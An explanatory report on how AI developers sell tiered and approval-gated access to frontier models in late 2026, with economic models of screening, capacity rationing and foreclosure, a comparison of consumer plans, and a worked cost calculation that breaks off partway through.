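# Price-tiered access to frontier AI and the distribution of power

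## What tiered access is and how it might concentrate power

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sell access to it in tiers, each with its own models, usage limits, price and conditions of entry. By late 2026, the leading companies' tiers differ widely. In October, OpenAI gave people who use its chatbot ChatGPT for free or on the cheapest paid plan a model called GPT-6 Luna, and gave customers on more expensive plans GPT-6 Sol, according to 凤凰网's *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026), a Chinese news report. Subscribers paying $20 a month can also use GPT-6.2 Astra for harder work. OpenAI released that model on November 17, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. OpenAI's rival Anthropic does not include the full hacking ability of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in any subscription. Security teams must apply to Anthropic for approval, under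 the terms in its *Claude Fable 5.2*. OpenAI's own staff have models that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI used one of them to work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology. Its six papers, dated December 4, present a counterexample, and the proof-checking program Lean has accepted the central theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

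The worry is that if the best AI goes to people who already have money or connections, they may extend their advantage until nobody else can check their power. Price differences alone don't prove this, because the argument that paid tiers lead to concentrated power has several steps, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others.

### The basic terms

A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its parameters, or weights, are a very long list of numbers that encode what it has learned. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it.

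Inference means running a trained model to get answers. Training is mostly an up-front expense, while inference costs money every time the model is used. Sellers meter inference in tokens, the small pieces of text that the model takes in and produces. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) compares this to electricity. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it sells to the general public. A customer who sends a 10,000-token report and gets back a 2,000-token summary pays 16 cents. Businesses mostly buy tokens through an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. Subscribers instead pay a flat monthly fee and have usage limits.

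An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf. To fix a faulty program, for example, it reads the files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again, using tokens at every step. This is a large part of why token consumption has grown so quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company's heaviest internal user consumes about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Six years earlier, the heaviest user consumed about 100,000.

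Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on their own or rented computers without going through the developer. Users still have to pay for the computing, so a model can be available to everyone but, in the terms of *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), accessible to few. The paper estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models at the time, took eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, even in compressed form. That is about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Smaller models run on a personal computer, and renting processors avoids the upfront cost of buying them.

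### Price gates and approval gates

People do not always choose their tier or know which one they are in. Donner's *Is Compute the New Airtime?* lists six ways people get AI: they buy tokens through an API, subscribe, run an open model themselves, use an account that an employer or university pays for, come across AI inside another company's app, or get it free as part of a large platform such as WhatsApp. Two users of the same brand may get different models, and so different answers.

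A price gate gives access to anyone who pays. With an approval gate, paying is not enough, because the seller or a government chooses who gets access. Anthropic uses both. Fable 5.2 comes with any of its paid plans but not, according to the company's list, with the free one, while Mythos 5.2 is for applicants who pass verification. Both gates can also apply to the same model. When a subscriber's question to Fable triggers an automatic safeguard on biology or computer security, a less capable Claude model often answers instead, so a customer who has paid for the top model may still not have it for certain questions. Teams with legitimate work in those fields can apply to have the safeguards adjusted.

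Price gates and approval gates give sellers different kinds of control. A seller with a price gate serves anyone who pays, while a company with an approval gate chooses its users and could favour or refuse a particular firm, profession or country. A subsidy helps poor customers get past a price gate but not an approval gate. Access limited to a developer's own staff is the narrowest form of approval gate, since outsiders cannot apply. A seller can also cut off all its customers at once, whatever they have paid, as Anthropic did when it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launching them. It later restored access.

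Tiers are only a few years old. ChatGPT began in November 2022 as a free service with the same model for everybody. OpenAI added its first paid plan, at $20 a month, in February 2023, and the AI Price Tracker dates the $200 Pro plan to December 5, 2024. OpenAI later introduced a cheap plan called Go and announced advertisements for it and the free tier. By October 2026, prices ranged from free to $500 a month, according to CostBench's *All ChatGPT Plans & Pricing*. Access that requires approval became prominent in 2026. *Behold Mythos!* describes how Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview under strict limits from early April, then released Fable 5 in June as a public version with safeguards. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and planned to widen access within days. In October, GPT-6 began to reach every tier of ChatGPT, as Moon (2026) reported in *GPT-6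 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, with free users receiving Luna.

### Availability, quality and quantity

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the gap between people on different tiers along three dimensions. The paper focuses on AI agents, and one of its four authors works at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models.

Availability is whether someone can use even a single agent. It depends partly on structural conditions: whether anyone offers the agent in that country, whether the law allows it, and whether the infrastructure to run it exists. It also depends on whether the person can afford the agent, work in a language it supports, and operate it.

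Quality is how good a single agent is. Sharp and colleagues include the intelligence of the underlying model, its speed, its reliability, the outside tools and databases it can use, and its disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service). An agent can be better in one of these respects without being better in the others. For example, Anthropic sells a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to two and a half times as quickly for double the price, with no gain in intelligence. Intelligence may also become cheap while the owners of important databases still keep most agents out. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, because they determine whether an agent can do valuable work and whether it can act or only advise.

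Quantity, meaning how many agents someone can run, is easy to overlook. According to Notebookcheck, in September 2026 a subscriber paying $100 a month could send GPT-6 Astra 50 messages a week in the ordinary chat window, while one paying $200 could send 200. If checking a contract takes five messages, a lawyer on the first plan could check ten contracts a week and a lawyer on the second could check forty. Testing the model would not reveal this difference, because both lawyers use the same one. Free users can have more quantity than either, since OpenAI gave them unlimited text chats in August, though with the weaker Luna model of the time.

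Agents widen the gaps between users because one person can run several at once. OpenAI found that by June 2026, its own staff at the 99th percentile of daily users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. Several limited agents may outperform one better agent, especially if they use different models and tools, but near-identical agents soon start to repeat one another, and adding more helps little.

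Sharp and colleagues see two differences between AI agents and older technology. First, someone with many agents is more like an employer with a workforce than a person with a better tool. Second, agents may bargain or bid against one another directly, for example over rent, in which case the owner of the weaker agent can lose money to the owner of the stronger one.

### Access, adoption, advantage and power

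All of this concerns access, meaning what people and organisations can use. Access can lead to adoption, adoption to advantage, and advantage to power, but any of these steps may not happen.

Adoption is how much people use AI, regardless of how much access they have. OpenAI's researchers have about as much access as anyone, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher there used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices. The tools had improved by then, but the researchers had had access to agents throughout. Adoption was also uneven within the company, with the 90th percentile above $7,000 a day, more than ten times the median.

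Advantage is what users gain over people without access. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI believes its agents are speeding up research meaningfully, but expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because tasks that agents do badly and the supply of computing power still limit it. Adoption brings no advantage when, for example, two firms bidding for the same contract both use the same model heavily and neither gains on the other.

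Power here means the ability to impose outcomes on others. It is concentrated when few people have it over many and nobody can readily stop or replace them. A company can have a large advantage without having such power. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released a broad range of new results on open mathematical problems, obtained with an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI had a real lead because nobody outside the company had that model. But it published the results, many of them with proofs that a computer can check, and solving the problems did not let it impose outcomes on anyone.

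### The argument in six steps

The case for treating tiers as a danger, and for doing something about it through rules on access, needs all of the following claims.

1. Tiers give some people stronger AI than others. "Stronger" covers quantity as well as quality. The claim is weak wherever a cheap tier is good enough for the task, since the expensive one then adds little beyond comfort.

2. The gap lasts long enough to matter. How long that is depends on the use. A few weeks may suffice to find a flaw in a rival's software and exploit it, and would be far too short to build up a dominant law firm.

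3. Those with access use it and gain. They may leave it idle, or lack the skills and knowledge that turn an agent's output into something of value. Sharp and colleagues stress that equal access can bring very unequal benefits for this reason.

4. The gains persist once others have the same AI. One mechanism is a loop in which a firm's private data make its agents better, better agents attract more customers, and the customers supply more data. On the other side, latecomers may get a cheaper and better model a year later without having paid for anyone's early mistakes.

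5. Persistent gains become power that others cannot check. Wealth is not yet power in this sense as long as competitors, courts, voters and journalists can do their work. The most troubling situation is exclusive access, in which a very small group has a capability that nobody able to check them has.

6. Widening access would reduce that power at an acceptable cost. This can fail even if everything before it is true. Some capabilities are dangerous in many hands, and the remedies have costs of their own. Sharp and colleagues warn that caps on agents could hold back innovation, and that a government which guarantees access through a single provider may lock its citizens into that provider.

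The whole argument can be doubtful even if each claim is likely. If each of the six steps has a hypothetical 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all six are true is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. But a failed step would rule out only the tiers as a cause, because power can build up around AI in other ways. Cloud companies, software platforms and financial institutions control much of what an agent can connect to, and they would still do so if every customer had the same plan.

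Access to AI might even spread power more widely. An agent that fills in forms, compares prices or drafts a policy proposal is worth most to people who could never afford a professional, and a start-up with capable agents may compete with firms that have far larger staffs. Sharp and colleagues regard neither outcome as inevitable, but they expect broad access to basic systems alongside continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

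Who gains power also depends on the type of gate. Price gates favour rich customers over poor ones. Approval gates favour the chosen organisations and, even more, the developer, which chooses them and keeps its strongest models for its own staff. A cheaper subscription could narrow the gap between customers, but not the gap between customers and the developer.

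## Why developers sell access in tiers

A developer may have four motives for selling access in tiers rather than selling its best model to everyone at a single price. It can make more money by charging eager buyers more than casual ones. It may have too little computing capacity to serve everyone well. If it has products of its own, it may want competitors' products to stay weaker. And it may worry that some buyers would use the model to do harm. A customer who reaches a usage limit sees the same message whatever the motive, so it helps to know what signs of each motive an outsider could look for.

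### Charging eager buyers more

Customers would pay very different amounts for the same model, but the seller does not know how much each would pay. With screening, the seller offers several versions, and buyers reveal by their choice what the product is worth to them.

Suppose an AI company has a hundred potential customers and can offer them either full access or a plan with a usage cap. Ten are professionals, who would each pay up to $250 a month for full access or $50 for the capped plan. The other ninety are casual users, who would each pay up to $30 a month for full access or $20 for the capped plan. Suppose, for now, that serving them costs nothing.

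If the company sells full access to everyone, it can charge no more than $30, because the casual users would leave at a higher price. It earns $3,000. If it charges $250 and sells only to the professionals, it earns $2,500. It earns more than in either case by offering both the capped plan at $20 and full access at $220. The casual users then pay a total of $1,800 and the professionals $2,200, which makes $4,000.

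The developer can't charge the professionals the full $250 because they would buy the capped plan instead. That plan is worth $50 to them and costs $20, so it would leave each of them $30 better off. Full access, worth $250 to them, must leave them at least $30 better off too, so its price can be at most $220. At $221, all ten would switch to the capped plan, and revenue would fall to $2,000.

The company caps the cheap plan because a more generous one would tempt professionals away from the expensive plan. The cap wastes $900 in total, since full access would be worth another $10 to each casual user and would cost nothing to provide. The company also has a reason to make the cheap plan worse in ways that only professionals mind. If dropping file uploads cut the capped plan's value to a professional from $50 to $40, and casual users did not care, the company could raise the price of full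 access to $230.

Whether the cap is wasteful depends on serving costs. Suppose it costs $5 to serve a customer on the capped plan and $25 to serve one with full access. Moving a casual user to full access would still create $10 of extra value, but it would now use $20 of extra resources. The cap therefore saves $10 per casual user, instead of wasting $10 as it did without serving costs.

| Offer | Profit, no serving cost | Total gain, no serving cost | Profit, with serving costs | Total gain, with serving costs |
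|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for all at $30 | $3,000 | $5,200 | $500 | $2,700 |
| Full access for professionals only at $250 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,250 | $2,250 |
| Capped at $20, full at $220 | $4,000 | $4,300 | $3,300 | $3,600 |

The total gain is the value of the plans to customers minus the cost of serving them. If serving customers costs nothing, the total gain is highest when everyone has full access, but if it does cost something, the tiered menu gives the highest total gain. The prices are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from prices alone whether a cap is wasteful.

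Compared with a single plan at $30, the menu mostly moves money from professionals to the company. A professional's net gain falls from $220 under the single plan to $30 under the menu. Casual users get less and pay less under the menu, but break even under either option. However, this calculation measures value by willingness to pay, which depends on income. A student who could build a career on full access, but has only $30 to spend, is counted as valuing it at $30.

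The company offers a cheap plan only if enough of its customers are casual users. The plan brings in $20 from each casual user, but it also forces the company to give each professional a $30 discount. If more than forty of the hundred customers were professionals, the discounts would cost more than the casual users pay, and the company would drop the cheap plan.

Real customers differ in many more ways than this. *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) considers a seller whose customers each have a range of tasks and value each task differently. Describing one customer fully would take a number for every task. The paper simplifies this by assuming that tokens turn into useful results in the same way whatever the task. The seller then needs only one number for each customer, roughly their overall demand for computing, and the problem becomes a version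 of the example above with many types of customer.

The paper's main result is that the seller earns most from committed-spend contracts. A buyer pays for a budget and spends it freely on different kinds of tokens, each priced at the cost of producing one more. The seller profits from what it charges for the budget and does not need to know what the tokens are for.

Smolin compares the theory with price lists in *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview by the Toulouse School of Economics. Anthropic's plans, from $20 to $200 a month, gave paying customers the same family of models but different amounts of computing, much as the theory predicts. OpenAI also reserved its advanced reasoning for its $200 plan. But API customers paid the same price per token regardless of how much they bought, which is not how a seller would maximize profit. Smolin infers that the companies were putting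 growth first, and notes that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell by about 90 percent in its first 16 months. Falling costs could also explain much of that drop.

*Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (Zhong, 2025) shows when a seller does better by giving everyone the same product and limiting only how much they use. In an older tradition in economics, sellers make the cheaper version worse. Customers in Zhong's model differ in urgency. An answer that arrives after a delay t is worth e^(−rt) to them, and r is higher for people in a hurry. The seller could offer some customers a slower or vaguer service, but the service that brings an answer soonest is the most profitable for every type of customer, so the seller varies only the usage cap. A reporter on deadline buys a small allowance because answers are worthless after the deadline, while a patient analyst buys a large one at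 a lower price per unit.

This explains why several plans often share one model, but not why ChatGPT's free users get Luna and subscribers get Sol. Zhong attributes menus of different models to other causes, such as the need to recover training costs and the fact that different models suit different tasks.

The clearest sign of screening is a limit that stays in place when lifting it would cost the seller almost nothing, such as at night, when many chips are idle. A unit price that falls as plans get bigger is weak evidence of screening, because sellers of all kinds give bulk discounts. In September 2026, for example, ChatGPT subscribers could pay twice as much for four times as many GPT-6 Astra messages, which halved the price per message.

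Screening works only while customers have no better alternative. If a free open-weight model were worth $60 to each professional in the example, they would pay no more than $190 for full access. According to TSE, customers with little at stake will move to cheap open models while those with the most at stake stay, and the seller should cut prices for those in between.

### Rationing computing capacity

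Another copy of a spreadsheet program costs its developer almost nothing to produce, but a language model requires new computation for every token. *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (2026), a study of AI pricing, notes that usage varies by orders of magnitude between customers, so under a flat price the heaviest users can consume far more than they pay for. This puts pressure on sellers to add limits. However, among seven companies whose prices the study could follow throughout, only Gamma changed its type of pricing, from a flat price per user to a subscription with a usage quota.

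The cost of one more answer depends on how busy the chips are. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, an essay from a technology business newsletter, argues that electricity is a small expense next to the chips, so owners will run them anyway. The relevant cost is the opportunity cost, the value of whatever else the chips could have been doing.

Suppose an hour on a group of chips takes $1 of electricity, and a business would pay $10 for that hour at midday. At night, when the chips would otherwise be idle, the seller can give the hour to free users for the $1 of electricity. At midday, giving it away costs the seller the $10 the business would have paid.

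Unused computing time cannot be stored, so chips that sit idle at night add no capacity at midday. Zhu (2026) explains in *Spot Markets for AI Inference* that sellers keep enough capacity ready for their busiest hour because loading a large model onto new chips takes minutes, too long to meet a sudden rush. On one public marketplace, the highest hourly traffic was 2.6 times the lowest. A fleet just large enough for that peak would be 69 percent busy on average.

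Faster replies also use more capacity. To produce each token, the chips have to read through the whole model, but they can do this for many requests at once. A bigger batch yields more tokens in total but makes each customer wait longer. A seller that promises quick replies must therefore keep its batches small, and each fast token takes up capacity that could have produced more than one slower token. Larger models need more chips, so a seller would have reason to give free users a smaller one even if it had no interest in screening customers.

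Most sellers handle this with a few fixed service levels. On October 31, 2026, priority treatment on one large service that routes requests to many models typically cost twice the standard rate, and work that could wait cost half. Zhu calculates that the best price for work that can wait is midway between the price of fast service and the cost of the capacity, including the value of any work displaced. If fast service costs $10 and the capacity is nearly free, the best price is about $5, which matches the usual half-price discount. If the chips are busy and the capacity is worth $6, the best price is $8. A fixed half-price discount is therefore about right when demand is low but too large when demand is high. In Zhu's simulation of one week, a seller that adjusted both its prices and its allocation of chips made 7.4 percent more profit than one with fixed discounts.

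*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) interprets priority levels and discounts as a charge for congestion, since every job the seller accepts slows down the others. The charge is only approximate, because the prices do not change with the load. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) propose a more exact version, in which users bid for a place in the queue and pay for the delay they impose on others. If going first is worth $5 to one user and $3 to another, the user who values it at $5 goes first and pays $3. In experiments, the auction raised the total value of users' places in the queue by 12 to 18.6 percent compared with an efficient ordering that ignored bids, and by more when requests that shared text also had similar values. However, value here means what users are willing to pay, so a rich user in a mild hurry would outbid a poor user with an emergency.

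When supply is short, in the simplest case a seller first serves whoever earns it the most, which may be its own business. In an unusually open account on an earnings call, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that the company gave chips first to its own applications, including the assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding tool GitHub Copilot, and then to research and product development. Customers of its cloud service Azure got the remainder. Hood said that Azure's growth figure would have been above 40 if all the newest chips had gone there. Stratechery reports that chief executive Satya Nadella justified the choice by the higher profit margins and longer-term value of Microsoft's own applications.

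When computing capacity is tight, an AI developer has to divide it among free users, subscribers, API customers and its own researchers. Free users are likely to face cuts first because they bring in little money. The developer's researchers pay nothing, but they may get chips ahead of paying customers because the next model depends on their work. Scarcity can therefore widen the gap between a developer and everyone else, even if no one plans it.

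The shortage was uneven in late 2026. In October, dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nick Patience cites a November survey by the analyst firm Futurum in which 62 percent of companies using Claude said limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. But the question covered plan allowances as well as capacity limits, and developers may set allowances for screening rather than because capacity is short. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers described AI start-ups that seemed to have rented too much capacity.

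If a developer limits access because computing capacity is scarce, the limit should tighten in busy hours or after a popular launch, and loosen when new chips arrive. Discounts at quiet times and slower service at busy times also suggest scarcity. A developer that is short of chips should also be holding back some of its own less valuable work, although outsiders can rarely check that.

### Favouring the seller's own products

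Some Azure customers sell products that compete with Microsoft's. Serving Microsoft's applications first may be the best use of scarce chips, but it also leaves fewer for those competitors. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier withholds or worsens an input that its competitors need.

A supplier can reduce the number of firms in an industry without competing in it. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models an AI monopolist that charges other businesses both for each use and for access. The usage charge raises their running costs, and the access charge reduces how many of them can survive. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year in an industry where firms charge 25 percent more than their running costs. That leaves a fifth of revenue, or $20 million, to cover fixed costs. If each firm has fixed costs of $1 million a year, the industry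 can support twenty firms. An annual access fee of another $1 million per firm cuts that to ten.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, adds a supplier that competes with its own customers. One company runs an AI model, sells access to it through an API, and offers its own application. Several competing developers can build similar applications on the same API, and consumers choose among the applications by quality and price. The supplier first sets the API price and decides what quality of service, such as speed, reliability and features, to give itself and its competitors. Competitors see these terms and decide whether to enter. Those that enter then put effort into their applications and set their prices.

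The supplier gives its competitors worse service than it gives itself if

α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > (p × ρ × η) ÷ q

The terms are:

- α: how much of an application's quality comes from the AI service, as opposed to the developer's own effort
- m: the supplier's profit margin on each sale of its own application
- S: the market share of the supplier's application
- s: the market share of each competing application
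- p: the price that competitors pay for the API
- ρ: the probability that a competitor enters the market
- η: how strongly entry responds to service quality, as the percentage change in entry when quality changes by one percent
- q: the quality of service that competitors get

The left side is what the supplier's application business gains from the difference in quality. The right side is the API revenue the supplier would lose because worse service drives competitors away. The temptation to give competitors worse service therefore grows with the margin on the supplier's own application and the importance of the AI service, and shrinks when API sales are lucrative or competitors can easily leave. A supplier that makes its money from applications is more tempted than one that relies on API sales.

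Even in the model, a difference in service does not prove sabotage. The (1 − S) term on the left side is the supplier's gain from improving its own application, which would remain even if competitors' service had no effect on the supplier's sales. Only the s term measures the gain from making competitors worse.

Besanson also considers developers who build their products around a supplier's API and would have to pay to switch. The supplier may treat them well at first to attract them, then lower the quality of its service until staying is no better for them than leaving. Software that lets developers swap one AI supplier for another reduces this danger.

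Besanson applies the model to companies as of April 2026 and rates Anthropic's consumer chatbot as a low risk, because about 80 percent of the company's revenue came from businesses and the API. Coding tools are more worrying, since Anthropic's Claude Code competes with products that run on Claude, such as Cursor, but Besanson found no public evidence that Anthropic was favouring its own tool. The estimates for individual companies are not very reliable. For Google, the paper reports a service gap of 0.27 on a scale from zero to one. But with the paper's own values for Google and twenty equal competitors, the left side of the condition cannot exceed 0.084 whatever the market shares are, and the gap must be smaller than that.

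The part of the paper that matters more for tiers concerns a supplier that withholds a better model from general sale. Besanson describes this with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the withheld model and the best one on general sale, as a share of the withheld model's capability. If the withheld model scores 100 on a test and the other scores 70, τ is 0.30. The exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who cannot use the better model. Besanson finds that the supplier's gain from withholding rises with τ as long as some customers are shut out, and with κ as long as the withheld model is better.

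Only the supplier and its chosen partners can use the stronger model to build better products. A larger τ increases their advantage, and a larger κ means fewer competitors share it.

For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Besanson puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 in computer security, compared with the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, and κ at about 0.95. These estimates describe an incentive and are little evidence of what Anthropic intended. They are also unreliable. The value of τ depends on which tests one chooses, and the value of κ doesn't match its definition, which would make it almost exactly 1 with about 12 partners among more than 300,000 business customers.

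The model behind them has larger problems. It includes only one supplier, while customers in April 2026 could choose between at least three big ones. Besanson acknowledges setting several of the other parameters by judgment. The argument that the gain rises with exclusivity also leaves out the revenue the supplier loses by not selling the withheld AI model. Without that cost, shutting out one more customer always benefits the supplier, and it is hard to see why a company would ever release its best AI model. Yet Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with the public Fable 5 about two months later.

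Besanson also assumes that competition between ordinary models does not erode the profits from a withheld model, and that those profits last as long as the supplier withholds it. This is true only while no competitor offers an equally good model. Anthropic's change to its Fable plans in July 2026 is evidence that competition can force a developer to open a tier.

An outsider could test for worse service by sending identical requests through a company's own application and its API at the same time of day, over several months. Besanson recommends this test but warns that the comparison is noisy, because the application may add its own instructions, search results or stored answers. For withheld models, an outsider could check which firms get access. It would be suspicious if a developer refused its competitors but admitted similar firms that do not compete with it.

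Even a real decline in service can be hard to interpret. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.7, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that the company had moved chips to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson points out that a capacity shortage or a change in the kind of work customers were sending could have produced the same complaints.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from misusers

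High prices don't reliably keep out customers who intend harm. A criminal group that expects to steal millions with a hacking tool may be willing to pay more for it than a hospital's security team. A seller worried about misuse therefore needs to check who its customers are and approve them before giving them access.

Economists would call the damage from misuse an externality, since it falls mainly on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. Besanson accepts that restricting a model can therefore be good for society, even when the developer also profits, if it prevents enough damage. If a release to everyone would cause $10 billion of damage and restricting access would prevent 60 percent of it, the restriction is worth having as long as the lost benefits and weaker competition cost less than $6 billion. Besanson estimates that the net effect of the restriction on hacking capabilities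 is anywhere between a $5 billion loss and a $5 billion gain to society each year.

Restricting access to a model prevents little damage once attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere, which can happen quickly. The restriction can still give defenders time to find and repair flaws before then, which was Anthropic's stated reason for limiting Mythos Preview. The company said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that similar capabilities would soon spread to people who might not use them safely.

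Stratechery supports using the model this way but also sees commercial reasons for the restriction. Anthropic was already short of computing capacity for its existing models, and opening Mythos to subscribers on flat-price plans would have made the shortage worse. A small group of large companies could also pay a great deal. Limited access makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation, and fewer good copies would let Anthropic charge more. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

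A company may well act on all of these reasons, but each would lead it to set its tiers differently. A developer concerned about misuse should restrict the dangerous capability and sell the rest, admit qualified defenders even if they are competitors, and widen access as its safeguards improve. Anthropic's partners for Mythos Preview included Google and Microsoft, both of which sell competing AI products. This is evidence against a simple attempt to keep rivals out, though it does not help a small security firm that cannot get access.

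The safeguards on Fable, which pass some questions about biology and computer security to a weaker model, are hard to explain by a shortage of chips or a plan to charge eager buyers more. A shortage would give Anthropic no reason to single out those subjects, and if the aim were to charge more, Anthropic would let buyers pay to have the safeguards removed.

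## What money buys in late 2026

In December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sold individuals a plan for about $20 a month, and plans for heavier users at $100 or $200. OpenAI included its best public model in the $20 plan, while Anthropic and Google included theirs as standard only in plans costing $100 or more.

| Plan | Monthly price | Best model included | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited everyday text chats |
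| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | As Free, with higher limits for files and images |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Five-hour and weekly limits on agent work |
| ChatGPT Pro | $100, $200 or $500 | GPT-6.2 Astra | No five-hour limit; allowance grows with price |
| Claude Free | $0 | Claude Sonnet | Five-hour and weekly limits |
| Claude Pro | $20 | Claude Opus | At least 5 times Free per five hours |
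| Claude Max | $100 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 times Pro, up to half of it on Fable |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 times Pro per week, up to half of it on Fable |
| Gemini Free | $0 | Google selects the model | Basic allowance |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 times Free |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon | 4 times Free |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 or 20 times AI Pro |

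Most of these figures come from the sellers: Anthropic's comparison of its plans, Google's *Get more out of Gemini* and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. The price of Go and the model on the free plan come from a guide by the software company Lindy. The $200 price of Claude Ultra comes from *Claude Pricing* (2026), a guide by AI Toolbox, which makes a browser extension. The guide says Ultra is the new name for Max 20x, and Anthropic's older list, *Choosing a Claude plan*, also prices Max 20x at $200. Google's prices also cover things other than AI, such as 5 terabytes of storage with AI Pro, so they overstate what customers pay for Gemini.

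### Which model

Plus subscribers can use Astra in the coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, an agent that uses a person's files and apps to do research and produce documents. In the ordinary chat window, OpenAI keeps its Astra-powered option, GPT-6 Pro, for more expensive plans. Google's $19.99 subscribers get Neon in the Gemini app, but in some countries they can use Gemini 4 Carbon in the AI mode of Google Search.

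Free ChatGPT users did not get the flagship in July either, when it was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). The free model in the table, GPT-5.6 Luna, is from the same generation as Sol. According to news reports in October, free users were moving to the newer GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's price list for large organisations that month included GPT-6 Luna only in Work and Codex. On that list, GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, about a fortieth and a thirty-third of Astra's current prices. These ratios don't measure quality, but the low price helps explain how OpenAI can offer unlimited text chats free.

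### How much of it

OpenAI estimated that a Plus subscriber's five-hour allowance would cover 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of the current Astra), 15 to 150 to GPT-6 Sol, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. The ranges are wide because a message may be a quick question or the start of a long agent task. The models share one allowance, so a subscriber who uses it up on Astra cannot switch to Luna.

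Subscribers can stretch the allowance by lowering the reasoning level, which controls how much the model thinks about a task. OpenAI says Astra at low effort can outperform Sol at high effort, so the stronger model is not always the more expensive choice.

Companies also change allowances without changing prices, so prices alone don't show how access differs between tiers. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit on Work and Codex after releasing GPT-5.6, then restored it in August for Plus but not for Pro, to manage its computing resources, as Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported. Later in the autumn, OpenAI doubled the Work and Codex allowance on the $100 plan but not on the $20 Plus plan, so the ratio between the two allowances doubled while both prices stayed the same.

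Anthropic gives no bulk discount on weekly usage. Its Max plan costs $100 a month and allows five times the usage of the $20 Pro plan, and Ultra costs $200 and allows ten times. People who pay more also get Fable, priority when traffic is high and, for verified Ultra accounts, no five-hour limit. They can claim monthly API credits equal to the price of their plan, $100 on Max and $200 on Ultra, so the subscription is in effect free for a programmer who would have bought those tokens anyway. Google does discount its top plan, which costs $199.99 and has four times the allowance of the $99.99 plan.

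Subscribers can pay to exceed most of these limits. Google sells credits to people who run out, and OpenAI sells credits and an instant reset of the Work and Codex allowance. OpenAI's credits only buy more of what the plan already offers, but a Claude Pro subscriber can use credits to reach Fable, which the plan's allowance does not cover.

### The price of an agent's work

Businesses that buy through the API pay for what they use and have no monthly allowance. The strongest models from the two leading sellers, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, while GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic. Both top models replaced versions that cost $10 and $50. Anthropic cut its price on November 9, and OpenAI matched it eight days later.

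Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 during a task. On Astra, the input costs 2 × $8 = $16 and the output costs 0.2 × $40 = $8, for a total of $24. On Sol, the same tokens cost $4 + $2 = $6. Running one such task each working day, 22 days a month, costs $528 on Astra or $132 on Sol.

Caching can cut the bill by more than half. An agent usually sends the model its whole history again at every step, so most of the input is text that the model has already processed. OpenAI stores such text and charges only $0.40 per million tokens to reuse it with Astra, a twentieth of the normal rate. Storing it for 30 minutes in the first place costs $10 per million. If 1.8 million of the 2 million input tokens are repeats, the task costs:

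- new input: 0.2 × $10 = $2.00
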